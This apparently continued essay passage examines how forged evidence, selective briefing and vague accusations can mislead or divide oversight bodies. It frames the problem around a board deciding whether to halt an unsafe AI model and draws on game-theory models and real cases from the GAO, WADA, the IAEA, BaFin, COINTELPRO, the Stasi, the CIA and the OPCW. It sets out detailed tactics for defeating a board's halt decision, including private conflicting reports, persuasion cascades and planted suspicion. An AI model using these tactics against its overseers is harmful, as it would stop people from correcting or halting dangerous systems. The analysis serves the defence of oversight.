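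An attacker would also find the private scheme easier to design. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti prove that a computer can find the best private scheme efficiently, even with many voters and many possible states of the world. For public reports, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best result, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. With private reports, the sender can check separately that each voter has a reason to follow her own recommendation. A public report gives all voters the same belief, so the sender must find a winning group that one belief can satisfy, which is the hard part. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) shows that the public problem probably stays hard even if the sender accepts a near-best scheme that voters have a slight reason to disobey.

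They note that the public model also fits people who pass on what they have heard. So if members compare reports, the attacker has less to gain and, in principle, a harder problem to solve. That difficulty doesn't protect a small board, though, because the results concern worst cases as the problem grows, and the calculations for seven directors and one yes-or-no question fit on a page.

### Choosing whom to inform first

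A sponsor can also exploit the structure of a group without telling anyone anything false. In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) model a sponsor who decides which members get a detailed report on a project. A member who makes the effort to read it learns whether the project would be good for her. In the basic case, the group has two members and both must approve.

Suppose a member gains 1 from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one, and reading the report lowers her payoff by 0.2. If she has no report, she approves the project when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be good for her. If she has one, she reads it when her estimate is between 20% and 80%, rejects the project without reading when her estimate is lower, and approves it without reading when her estimate is higher.

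Suppose a project needs the approval of two members. The supporter thinks it has a 60% chance of being good for her, the sceptic thinks it has a 40% chance of being good for him, and any project good for the sceptic is also good for the supporter. If the sponsor gives the report to the sceptic, the project passes 40% of the time. If the sponsor gives the report only to the supporter, the project passes 60% of the time, because her approval after reading it raises the sceptic's estimate from 40% to 0.4/0.6, or 67%, and he approves without reading anything. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

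The cascade fails when the supporter is too enthusiastic. If she had started at 90%, she would have approved without opening the report, and the sceptic would have learned nothing from her support. The sponsor would then have had to let the sceptic read the report. In larger groups whose members' interests line up in the same way, the person to convince is usually the most sympathetic member who will still read the report and whose approval will sway the member with the deciding vote.

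Cascades also explain how an extra veto can help a sponsor. A member who decides alone and whose estimate starts at 15% will never read the report, so the project has no chance. If a second member with a veto starts at 25%, she is willing to read it, and her approval raises her colleague's estimate to 0.15/0.25, or 60%. The project now passes a quarter of the time, although it needs two approvals instead of one. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, this happens only if the members' interests are similar enough for one to learn from the other's approval.

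Conversation between members doesn't stop a simple cascade. Once the first reader knows that the project suits her, she wants it to pass as much as the sponsor does, so she has no reason to hand her colleague the report. Conversation does stop a bolder version, in which the sponsor leaves each member unsure whether the other has read the report, because one member can defeat it by asking the other. Suppose each member initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the project suits her, and would raise that to 80% if she knew the other had approved it after reading the report. The sponsor secretly gives the report to the first member 31% of the time, to the second 31% of the time, and to neither the rest of the time. A member without the report thinks it likely enough that her colleague has read it, so she approves. If the members don't talk, the project passes about 62% of the time instead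 of 40%, and in more than half of those cases nobody has read the report.

Comparing documents protects an oversight body well against a sponsor who tells members different things, but poorly against one who chooses which member to brief first. If a chief executive briefs one respected director in depth and lets her reassure the others, there may be no contradictory reports to find.

### When a colleague may be lying

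So far, every director who reported a "danger" warning has told the truth about it. But a director who wanted a halt for other reasons could invent a warning, and an executive caught telling directors different things could accuse an honest director of inventing one. Computer scientists have studied this problem since Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described it in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They wanted computer systems to keep working when a faulty part sends conflicting information to the others.

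"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commander who sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee that loyal lieutenants will obey a loyal commander and also act alike. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the second tells him that the order was "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first must attack. If the commander sent them different orders, the first lieutenant sees the same messages, so he will attack in that case too. But then the second lieutenant is loyal. He has received "retreat" and heard about "attack",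 so by the same reasoning he must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true versions against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest, so they end up with the same three versions and reach the same answer.

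In general, coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 participants, including the commander. (If 3m were enough, three generals could cope with one traitor among them by each simulating m generals, but the argument about the two lieutenants shows that they can't.) More traitors also require more rounds of relaying messages. An executive and seven directors make eight participants, which is enough to cope with two liars, such as the executive and one complicit director, but coping with three would require ten.

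Signatures remove this bound. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order and everyone can check a signature, a lieutenant can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. If a treacherous commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants show each other the signed orders, see the contradiction, and take an action they agreed on in advance. Three participants can now cope with one traitor, and larger groups with any number, provided the loyal members' messages get through.

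Committee members can face the same problem as the first lieutenant. If one director's report reads "safe" and a colleague says hers reads "danger", the first director can't tell from the conversation whether the executive or the colleague is lying. The board knows the reports conflict but may suspect the wrong person. If both directors can produce originals signed by the executive, they know that the executive sent both. A tamper-evident log of what each director received could serve the same purpose.

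The 3m + 1 bound doesn't set a minimum size for boards, because it depends on private messages, which allow a traitor to tell each colleague something different. Directors in one room all hear the same statement, so a dishonest one has to tell everybody the same lie. The lieutenants also follow an agreed procedure exactly, whereas directors have their own opinions and interests and may disagree about what to do with the same reports.

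Even a perfect solution to the generals' problem ensures only that the generals agree, not that the commander's order is wise. If an executive signs one false report and sends it to all seven directors, they will find no contradiction between their copies. On the board described here, the executive could still prevent 43% of needed halts this way.

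## Forged evidence in undercover tests and real cases

In 2008 and 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran an undercover test that is the closest thing to an experiment on how real oversight bodies handle forged evidence. It targeted institutional review boards, the panels of scientists and non-scientists that must approve medical research on human subjects before it begins. A board can approve a study, ask for changes or reject it. The investigators had to win a vote for approval, because a deadlock would have kept the study from starting.

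### An invented company and a risky device

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, describes how the investigators set up a medical device company with made-up officers and only a mailbox for an address. Its product, a device to help women heal after surgery, matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The investigators, who had no medical expertise, assembled a research plan from material on the internet and kept parts of it vague. They also forged a CV and a medical licence, with a realistic-looking number, for the researcher in charge. They then applied to three commercial review boards, dealing with them only by email and fax.

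Two of the boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. One asked for the results of earlier animal tests mentioned in the plan. Its manager later told the GAO that she had worried about infection and sepsis. The other asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record his incisions, and voted unanimously to reject the study. One member called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators withdrew both applications.

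The remaining board approved the study by seven votes to none, and its meeting minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) identifies the board as Coast IRB, a company in Colorado Springs. The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board skipped a risk assessment for that reason. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. Coast never asked for the animal results. It asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read, which the investigators wrote using more material from the internet.

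None of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence. The two that withheld approval had read the research plan critically but had not spotted a forgery. To answer each of their questions, the investigators would have had to forge another technical document, which they were unable to do. This defence works best against outsiders, because someone at a real device company could probably have answered the questions. An AI developer's staff could probably do the same if the forged evidence concerned one of their own models.

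The investigators also invented a review board and registered it with the US Department of Health and Human Services through an online form. They then named it in the device company's application for an "assurance", a promise to follow federal ethics rules. An organisation must make this promise before it can get federal money for research on people. The law required the department to consider whether the review board was adequate. The department approved the application and listed the fake company in its online directory.

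Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. Officials told the GAO that they didn't check whether the information was true and wouldn't find it worthwhile even with more resources. They expected to catch a dishonest applicant later, when it asked for money. But the fake company had already put its assurance number on its website, and people at one of the boards that turned down the device said the number had made the company more credible. Checking the number would only have reassured them, because the department really had issued it, in response to a false application.

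The fake study also disrupted many real ones that may have been sound. Coast agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new subjects join existing ones until it satisfied the FDA that it had fixed its procedures. It was overseeing about 300 active studies by some 3,000 researchers. The FDA had no specific knowledge that any of them lacked proper protection, and described the restrictions as precautionary.

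### What three trials can establish

One approval from three boards suggests a failure rate of a third, but three is a tiny sample. Suppose that every review board had the same probability p of approving the fake study. If p were only 0.84%, at least one of three boards would still approve it 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0084)^3 ≈ 0.025

If p were 90.6%, there would be an equally small chance that no more than one of them approved it:

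(1 − 0.906)^3 + 3 × 0.906 × (1 − 0.906)^2 ≈ 0.025

Statisticians usually rule out a rate only if it makes a result at least this extreme less likely than that. By this standard, the true rate could be anything from about 1% to 91%. The forged CV got past all three boards, but even that result is compatible with a rate as low as 29%. Two of the boards might have checked the CV later if the investigators had not withdrawn. The GAO would have needed to test around 85 boards to estimate a rate of about a third to within ten percentage points.

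The investigators looked for boards with less burdensome initial paperwork, which may well be more lenient than average, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not have fixed that. They also used a single fake study, and a better or worse one could have given a different result. Still, the test shows that at least one working board, which oversaw hundreds of real studies, could unanimously approve a dangerous fake study that a database search would have exposed.

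### How to test a board for division

The GAO measured how easily it could fool review boards. It did not measure division, and the results show little sign of any. Coast's members all voted yes, and another board's all voted no. Nobody recorded what individual members believed before they met, or whether Coast's members still trusted one another afterwards.

A test of division at an AI developer's board would have to record both. The organisers could recruit panels of seven people with boardroom experience and ask each panel whether to halt a model that customers already use, with four votes needed. The 20 test runs from the earlier example would make a good case file because the correct answer is known to be an 85% chance that the model is unsafe. The organisers would randomly assign the panels different versions of the file.

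| Version of the file | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| All 20 runs, sent to every director | How much directors disagree, and how often they err, without an attack |
| All 20 runs, plus a forged memo in which the head of safety admits exaggerating | Whether one fabrication changes or delays the vote |
| The ten worst runs for some directors and the other ten for the rest | Whether discussion can repair selective framing |
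| Conflicting summaries from one executive, sent privately | Whether directors compare what they received |
| All 20 runs, plus a genuine warning from a junior employee | How often directors dismiss a true document as a fake |

Each director would privately write down an estimate of the danger and how much they trusted each source and colleague. They would do this before the discussion, after it, and again once the organisers had revealed the attack. In panels with the split file, the discussion would have worked if everyone ended near 85%. If they settled on 53%, they would only have averaged their conclusions.

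The attack would have divided a panel if its members ended with estimates 60 points apart and adjourned without a vote, while panels with the complete file voted. A panel with the same gap in estimates would not count as divided if it still halted the model on time.

To measure recovery, the organisers could bring the panels back a few weeks later to decide about another model, using only genuine evidence from the same safety team. If panels that had seen the forged memo gave the team's report less weight than the other panels did, the damage would have continued after the correction.

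The study would need about 32 panels for each version of the file to have an 80% chance of detecting an attack that raised the share of wrong or missing decisions from 10% to 40%. Five versions would require 160 panels and 1,120 people, about eight times as many people as in the Dutch experiment with board members. Detecting a smaller effect would require more.

A company can't run this on its own board, because it has only one board and the directors would be on their guard after the first attempt. It could still run an occasional drill to see whether anyone asks for the original logs, and how long two directors with conflicting summaries take to discover the conflict. Like the GAO's test, a drill could reveal a weakness but not how often it would matter.

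The directors would have to agree beforehand to unannounced drills, and someone would need to stop the exercise before a real decision was based on planted evidence. It would also be wise to get a real colleague's permission before forging a memo in their name, because some people might remain suspicious of them afterward. The GAO's investigators took a similar precaution when a real company sent their fake review board plans for a trial involving invasive surgery, declining the work and destroying the documents.

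### Planted messages in the Moscow laboratory's data

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) decides whether national anti-doping agencies follow its rules. In 2016 an inquiry it had commissioned exposed a centralised Russian doping scheme, in which the Moscow laboratory reported positive tests as negative. Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, had made the allegations public. WADA (2021) explains that it needed the laboratory's database to pursue the athletes involved, but that Russian authorities refused access for years because of a criminal investigation. In September 2018 WADA reinstated the Russian national agency, RUSADA, on condition that WADA received authentic data. In January 2019 its experts copied more than 23 terabytes of the laboratory's data in Moscow.

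WADA also had an older copy of part of the database, which a whistleblower had supplied in October 2017. It covered samples from January 2012 to August 2015, according to *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport award that decided the resulting dispute.

The database included a message board for laboratory staff. In August 2019 Russia's sports minister sent WADA a letter pointing to messages in which Rodchenkov and a colleague seemed to discuss making clean samples look dirty and taking money from athletes. The messages supported Russia's account that Rodchenkov had run a private extortion racket and that there had been no state scheme.

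WADA's experts compared the two copies. Three messages had different contents, ten appeared only in the new copy, and 25 appeared only in the old one. A message that read "OK" in the old copy now told a colleague to apply "the scheme" and take his bonus home. The 25 missing messages included some that implicated Evgeny Kudryavtsev, a laboratory employee who had been a key witness against Rodchenkov in other cases.

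The Russian side had pointed WADA to these messages. Sports Integrity Initiative's *Moscow LIMS manipulation* (2019) reports that the board held 11,227 messages, so WADA might never have looked closely at the planted ones otherwise. A forger who wants to change a decision has to draw attention to the forgery, which also makes it more likely to be checked.

The comparison proved that the copies differed, but not which of them was false. RUSADA argued that nobody had verified the whistleblower's copy. WADA's experts answered this using only the new data. Deleted files often stay on a disk until something overwrites them, so the experts could recover deleted logs that contained the original versions of the three altered messages. These originals matched the whistleblower's copy. The altered messages also had identification numbers that did not follow the order of their dates. Where a new text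 was too long to fit in the old one's space, the database had split it in two, which the experts saw nowhere else.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport held that this was enough to prove the three alterations without the older copy. It relied on the older copy to find that ten messages had been planted and 25 deleted. RUSADA's own expert could not explain how messages from a fake copy could have ended up among the deleted files of the laboratory's database.

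Other mistakes were cruder. The laboratory's system administrator had set the computer's clock back to 2015 while changing files. An attempt to restore the date to 8 January 2019 swapped the day and month, setting the clock to 1 August. Russian experts said he had deleted 450 backups to free up space, but the disk was about 93% empty. In October 2019 Russia supplied more data to support its explanation, and WADA's experts found signs that someone had altered this too, only days before Russia handed it over.

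RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings. It said that staff had deleted and changed files while routinely operating a live system, after WADA had failed to tell them how to preserve it. It complained that WADA had spent more than 6,000 hours on the analysis, while RUSADA got a fraction of the time and never saw some files behind the whistleblower's copy. It also said it had never had access to the laboratory's data. WADA did not accuse RUSADA of making the changes, but the tribunal held it responsible under rules that don't require fault.

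The Investigative Committee of Russia, the police agency that controlled the laboratory, maintained that the data it handed over were authentic. It blamed Rodchenkov and unidentified others for changing the database, citing remote logins from the United States and Germany in 2015 and 2016. But the last recorded remote login was in June 2016, and the tribunal dated the alterations to between November 2018 and January 2019. RUSADA's complaint about the missing files is stronger. WADA withheld them to protect a confidential source, which made its evidence harder for the other side to test. The complaint matters less for the messages, because RUSADA did receive that part of the copy.

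The forgery did not protect RUSADA from penalties. WADA records that its executive committee voted unanimously in December 2019 to declare the agency non-compliant and seek four years of penalties. A year later, the tribunal upheld the finding but set the penalties at two years. The committee's vote shows no sign that the planted messages split it. Play the Game (2020), which comments on sports politics, wrote that the Russian scandals had left deep rifts among anti-doping organisations, but it was describing years of controversy, not the effect of the planted messages.

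The deletions did more damage than the planted messages. WADA's investigators had identified 298 athletes with suspicious samples, and Sports Integrity Initiative reports that the changes "materially prejudiced" the cases against 145 of them. Whoever made the deletions seems to have worked from the evidence that the 2016 inquiry had published. In one series of 2012 samples, the 38 suspicious findings the inquiry had published were missing, but 17 unpublished ones remained.

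WADA later recovered much of the missing data, according to LawInSport's *WADA's 'Operation LIMS' investigation reaches important milestone with more than 200 sanctions*. By the end of April 2026 the investigation had led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes, with four cases still open, The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026) reported. Some of these sanctions may have come from the 145 damaged cases. But the tribunal concluded that the deletions make it impossible ever to know how many cheats escaped.

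### The Niger uranium documents

In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was investigating whether Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and reporting to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and Britain alleged that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA asked the US for its information, and in February received documents suggesting that Niger had planned to send Iraq several tons of "pure uranium". The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a March memo, says the documents came from a foreign government and the US expressed concern about their veracity when it passed them on.

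According to the US broadcaster VOA, the IAEA compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents with those of correspondence from Niger's government, which the forger had not supplied. Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* reported that the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic". The check had taken five weeks at most. In its memo four days after ElBaradei's statement, the CIA said it did not dispute the conclusion.

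ElBaradei said that "these specific allegations" were unfounded, and that the IAEA would still look at any new evidence. That wording was right, because exposing a forgery doesn't prove that its claims are false. If the incident report that raised the director's estimate of danger from 20% to 60% turns out to be fake, the estimate should generally go back to 20%, not to zero. It might fall a little further if a real danger would have given the forger real evidence to use.

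The US-led invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke. The Niger documents were only one part of the case for war, so checking them earlier would not necessarily have prevented the invasion. The Security Council was badly split at the time, but over the whole question of invading Iraq, and the documents did little to cause that split.

### Wirecard and its regulator

Wirecard was a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after money went missing from its books. Commercial Payments International's *ESMA find loopholes in German supervision of Wirecard's financial reporting* gives the amount as €1.9 billion. The Financial Times had published allegations of accounting fraud at Wirecard well over a year before the collapse. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had bet against the company.

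Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, acted against Wirecard's accusers. In February 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint over suspected market manipulation, naming two Financial Times journalists. *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin* (2022) examines both decisions.

The warning that prompted the ban came indirectly from Wirecard. According to testimony to the German parliament's later inquiry, a lawyer for the company told prosecutors in Munich about an alleged plot to extort money from it by threatening more hostile press coverage. The prosecutors passed this on to BaFin, which announced the ban a few days later. The prosecutors were a public authority but not an independent source, because what they knew came from the company. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists in September 2020.

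The forged papers in the case went to Wirecard's auditor, EY, and supposedly proved that the missing money was in bank accounts in the Philippines. In June 2020 the two banks said the documents were false. It is much clearer that the accounts were false than who, if anyone, deliberately invented the extortion plot. If someone at Wirecard did, the plot was a successful information attack on BaFin.

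In early 2019, BaFin asked the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a separate body that examined listed companies' accounts, to look into Wirecard. FREP had not finished when the company collapsed. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed the work of both bodies in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). The two bodies did not agree on what each should do about fraud, according to ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case*. EU Reporter's *ESMA identifies deficiencies in German supervision of Wirecard financial reporting* (2020) reports that confidentiality rules may also have stopped them from sharing relevant information, and that teams inside BaFin coordinated poorly. This resembles a hidden profile, though ESMA did not say that pooling the facts would have exposed the fraud.

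In Gulf Times' *EU watchdog slams Germany for lapses in Wirecard fraud*, BaFin said that it could not report a company to prosecutors based on press articles alone, and FREP accused ESMA of hindsight bias. BaFin has a point, since a regulator that acted on every hostile article would be easy to manipulate. But it had acted against the journalists after a second-hand warning that came originally from the company they were investigating. This may have been legal, since different laws applied to the two decisions, but it meant that the people making the accusation faced a criminal complaint before anyone had finished checking the accounts. ESMA's review doesn't settle whether that was reasonable, because it left out both the short-selling ban and the action against the journalists, as the German politician Giegold pointed out.

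### Who checked, and whether it helped

| Case | Independent source | Time before exposure | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake medical device | The FDA's online database | Coast never noticed | About 300 real studies could not recruit |
| Moscow data | An older copy and recovered files | 10 months from copying to WADA's finding | An unknown number of cheats escaped |
| Niger documents | Letters from Niger's government | Five weeks at most | The allegation had already helped to argue for war |
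| Wirecard | The banks named in the documents | 16 months after the short-selling ban | The €1.9 billion was still missing |

The quality of the forgeries doesn't explain these differences very well. The changes to the Moscow data were by far the most elaborate, and WADA caught them, while Coast could have caught the false FDA clearance in minutes. Every case had a source that the forger did not control, but the cases differed in whether anyone had a reason to consult it. WADA had been fighting with Russian officials for years and had made authentic data a condition of reinstatement. The IAEA had to give the Security Council an answer that hostile governments would search for flaws. Coast sold reviews and advertised their speed, so a suspicious reviewer would have slowed down the business. BaFin had a warning that cast the company as the victim, which gave it a reason to investigate the critics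 first.

Four cases are too few to prove that incentives matter most, and they are a biased selection because the table includes only forgeries that were eventually exposed. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often oversight bodies miss a forgery.

These cases are also poor evidence about whether forgeries divide oversight bodies. Coast and WADA's executive committee both voted unanimously, though Coast's decision was wrong and the committee's was right. The Security Council had many other reasons to disagree. BaFin acted decisively, but against the wrong people. Real oversight bodies have made bad decisions based on false evidence, but none of these cases shows a forgery turning a body's members against each other.

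Speed mattered less than whether the body could still change its decision. WADA took much longer than the IAEA, but it could reopen cases for years afterwards because it had kept its own copies of the data. The IAEA answered quickly and correctly, but it had no power over the governments that were preparing to invade. An AI developer's board that catches a forged test result after ten months can still withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but if the company has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, other people will already have copies.

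## How accusations and leaks turn members against each other

Directors can catch an executive who tells them different things by comparing the reports they received, but only if they are willing to share them. An attacker can undermine that willingness without tampering with the evidence. Even a false rumour that a board member is working for the other side may be enough.

### A vague accusation

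Suppose a seven-member board hears a rumour that an unnamed director is disloyal. One director thinks the rumour is 60% likely to be true and has no reason to suspect any of her six colleagues more than the others, so she gives each a 10% chance of being the disloyal one. She therefore runs a 10% risk of telling the disloyal director if she confides in one colleague, and a 60% risk if she speaks at a full meeting.

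Say this is also the board whose executive is blocking a halt by sending "safe" reports to four directors and "danger" reports to three. She has a "safe" report, and she wonders how many colleagues to compare it with. If she picks them at random and they all show her what they really received, her choices look like this:

| Colleagues she asks | Chance that one of them is disloyal | Chance of finding a "danger" report |
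|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 30% | 95% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% |

The rumour discourages the full meeting most, which is the one place where the lie would certainly come out. Two quiet conversations would probably expose it too, at a third of the risk. On this board that would even be enough to pass the motion, since hers would be the fourth vote for a halt. (The executive can plan around a standing audit committee, but not so easily around colleagues she chooses on the day.)

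Her fear is also partly misplaced. The executive wrote the reports, so a disloyal colleague who described them to him would reveal only that directors had begun comparing them. She has better reason to keep quiet if she knows something the executive doesn't, such as the name of an employee who warned her.

An accusation against a named colleague would do less harm to discussion. If she put the whole 60% on one man, she could talk freely to the other five, and he could answer the charge. Nobody can answer a charge against no one in particular, and clearing people one at a time works slowly. If an investigation clears one colleague beyond doubt, the chance that the board has a disloyal member falls only from 60% to 56%:

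(0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.56

Clearing one colleague raises the probability that each of the remaining five is guilty from 10% to 11%. After five have been cleared, the probability for the last one is 20%, although nobody has produced any evidence against him.

In 2009, Claudia Toma and Fabrizio Butera tested something close to this by giving hidden-profile tasks to groups of three and setting some groups to cooperate and others to compete. Members of competing groups held back more of the facts that only they knew, and their groups made worse decisions. In a second experiment, mistrust helped predict how members shared and used information. But the bad decisions came mainly from members' reluctance to give up their first preference, not from the missing facts. The mistrust also came from competition rather than an accusation, so the result supports the calculation only indirectly.

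### Two police agencies that set out to create suspicion

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a group of secret programmes to disrupt American political organisations, including the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan and the Black Panther Party. One of its original aims was to increase factionalism among the communists. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated in 1975 and 1976. James Adams, a senior FBI official, testified to the committee that under COINTELPRO the bureau had told its informants to spread dissension in the groups they reported on. The bureau also sent anonymous letters, created fictitious organisations and spread false rumours that particular members were informants.

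In 1964 the FBI forged an informant's report in the handwriting of William Albertson, a Communist Party official in New York, and left it for a fellow member to find. Albertson had never been an informant, but the party expelled him. The FBI later boasted in a memo that the operation had crippled the party's organisation in the state.

In 1970 the FBI sent an anonymous letter to Eldridge Cleaver, a Black Panther leader living in Algeria, telling him that the party's leaders in California were undermining him. According to the staff of the Senate's Church Committee, Cleaver assumed a colleague had written it and expelled three of the party's representatives abroad. A year later the party split between his followers and those of its co-founder, Huey Newton.

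It is harder to say how much of that split the FBI caused. Cleaver wanted armed struggle while Newton had turned towards community programmes, and the two men lived on different continents. Much of the evidence that COINTELPRO worked also comes from FBI offices' reports to headquarters, and those offices had a motive to claim credit. The three expulsions are better evidence than the split because they followed a particular letter.

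East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, put the same aim in writing in 1976. Its Directive 1/76 told officers to provoke, exploit and deepen differences among the state's opponents, a method it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2025), published by the Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the East German dictatorship, explains that the Stasi did this because Western governments were watching East Germany more closely by the mid-1970s and the country's rulers wanted repression to look less public and less brutal.

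Stasi officers investigated a target's family, friends and colleagues before planning what to do, according to the archive site Stasi-Mediathek. The plan might include rumours or anonymous letters meant to make members of a group suspect one another. *“Zersetzung” as a Form of Modern Repression* describes interference in people's social and working lives meant to destabilise them psychologically.

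The directive proves what the Stasi wanted but gives little evidence of how often it succeeded. Opposition groups also contained many real informants, so it is hard to separate suspicion that the Stasi manufactured from suspicion that was correct. Some targets carried on anyway, including Bärbel Bohley and Ulrike Poppe, who helped found two of the opposition movements of 1989 after the Stasi had tried for years to isolate them. Decomposition may still have delayed those movements.

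None of these groups was an oversight body, and they were unusually easy to deceive about their own members. Albertson's comrades could not ask to see the FBI's files. A company board can hire an outside investigator, question the accused director and look at email records, though it may have to do this while a decision is pending.

### The CIA's search for a Soviet mole

An organisation can also divide itself. Anatoliy Golitsyn, an officer of the Soviet security service, the KGB, defected to the United States in 1961. He warned the CIA that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him and that it had an agent inside the CIA, known as "Sasha". James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed Golitsyn. In 1964 another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected and reported that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had shot President Kennedy the year before.

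Nosenko was already under suspicion when he arrived, because Golitsyn, an earlier KGB defector, had predicted that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. When Nosenko contradicted Golitsyn, that looked like part of the plot. If he had agreed, that would have seemed to confirm Golitsyn's account, including the plot. But if contradiction makes the plot more likely, agreement must make it less likely, so anyone who sees confirmation either way is no longer testing the theory. The CIA held Nosenko without trial for more than three years and concluded in 1968 that he was genuine.

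The search for the mole spread to the CIA's own officers. *In His Defector He Trusted*, published by the French intelligence research centre CF2R, records that the CIA and FBI began a joint investigation in November 1964, mainly inside the CIA's Soviet division. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, soon decided that it was futile and pulled out in April 1965. The CIA continued until 1974 but never found the mole. Several officers' careers ended or stalled, and in 1980 Congress allowed the agency to compensate them. This outcome is close to what the calculation about the seven directors would predict, since clearing one officer did little to reduce suspicion of the rest.

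Most historians treat Golitsyn as a real defector who came to believe his own speculation. If they are right, the CIA did the damage to itself and there was no information attack. Tennent Bagley, a CIA officer who handled Nosenko, disagreed, and maintained for the rest of his life that the KGB had sent Nosenko to mislead the agency. He was still arguing with CIA veterans and historians decades later, and he spoke at the conference recorded in the Wilson Center's *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (2014). CIA's *Of Moles and Molehunters*, a review of the literature, describes a dispute over Nosenko between the counterintelligence staff and the Soviet division.

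Opinions of Angleton vary just as much. Robarge (2009), the agency's own historian, calls the subject a wilderness in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*. The encyclopedia article *James Jesus Angleton* notes that some people see the mole hunt as a destructive witch hunt and others as caution that later moles vindicated. The second view seems weak. Aldrich Ames, the most damaging of those moles, began selling secrets in 1985, about ten years after Angleton left. His case shows that the KGB could recruit a CIA officer, which few people doubted, but it doesn't support Golitsyn's particular claims or justify how the agency treated Nosenko.

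### The dispute over Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an oversight body that checks whether countries obey the treaty banning these weapons. The suspicion there began with real disagreement among its own inspectors.

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed a Syrian government chemical attack and bombed Syria a week later. Syria and its ally Russia said rebels had staged the scene. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether there had been a chemical attack, but not who was responsible. Its final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

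In May 2019 a website critical of Western policy in Syria published an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He had studied the two gas cylinders found at the scene and thought it more likely that they were placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. In October Brendan Whelan, the main author of the mission's first draft report, used the name "Alex" to present his own objections to a panel in Brussels. WikiLeaks then published a series of internal documents.

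#### The inspectors' case

Henderson (2020), in *Statement by Ian Henderson*, objected that in July 2018 managers had set up a "core team" that excluded the inspectors who had worked in Douma. He said those inspectors had serious doubts at the time that a chemical attack had happened, and that the final report came to the opposite conclusion without making clear which new evidence had led to the change.

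Whelan (2026) mostly criticizes the final report's omissions. The mission consulted German military toxicologists in June 2018. According to *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* (Maté, 2026), the toxicologists advised that chlorine did not fit the victims' rapid foaming at the mouth or their apparent collapse where they were. The final report didn't mention the consultation. Whelan also argues that the samples contained no more of certain chlorinated chemicals than one would expect in nature.

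Whelan had first raised this inside the OPCW. He wrote to the director-general, Fernando Arias, in March and April 2019, and in June received a reply reminding him of his secrecy agreement. In August he asked two former colleagues, who had been at the meeting with the toxicologists, to take the matter up. They forwarded his email to the director-general's chief of cabinet, who answered that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". This is Whelan's own account, and both he and Maté wrote for The Grayzone, which has campaigned on the inspectors' side. But he says the instruction comes from an email that the OPCW itself submitted to a tribunal.

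#### The organisation's reply

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) replied that neither man knew enough to judge the final report. Henderson had never been a formal member of the mission, and Whelan had never left the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training for fieldwork. The mission did most of its analysis in the seven months after they stopped contributing, when it consulted three outside experts on engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Whelan had also confirmed in writing that he agreed with the July 2018 interim report.

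The inquiry interviewed 29 people, but the two inspectors, Henderson and Whelan, refused to cooperate. It found that Henderson had recruited university professors to help him, against the mission leader's instructions, and had given them a USB drive of highly protected files. Whelan had discussed protected information with staff who had no need to know it. The inquiry called these breaches deliberate and serious, but it did not have enough evidence to find that either man had given Henderson's assessment to the website.

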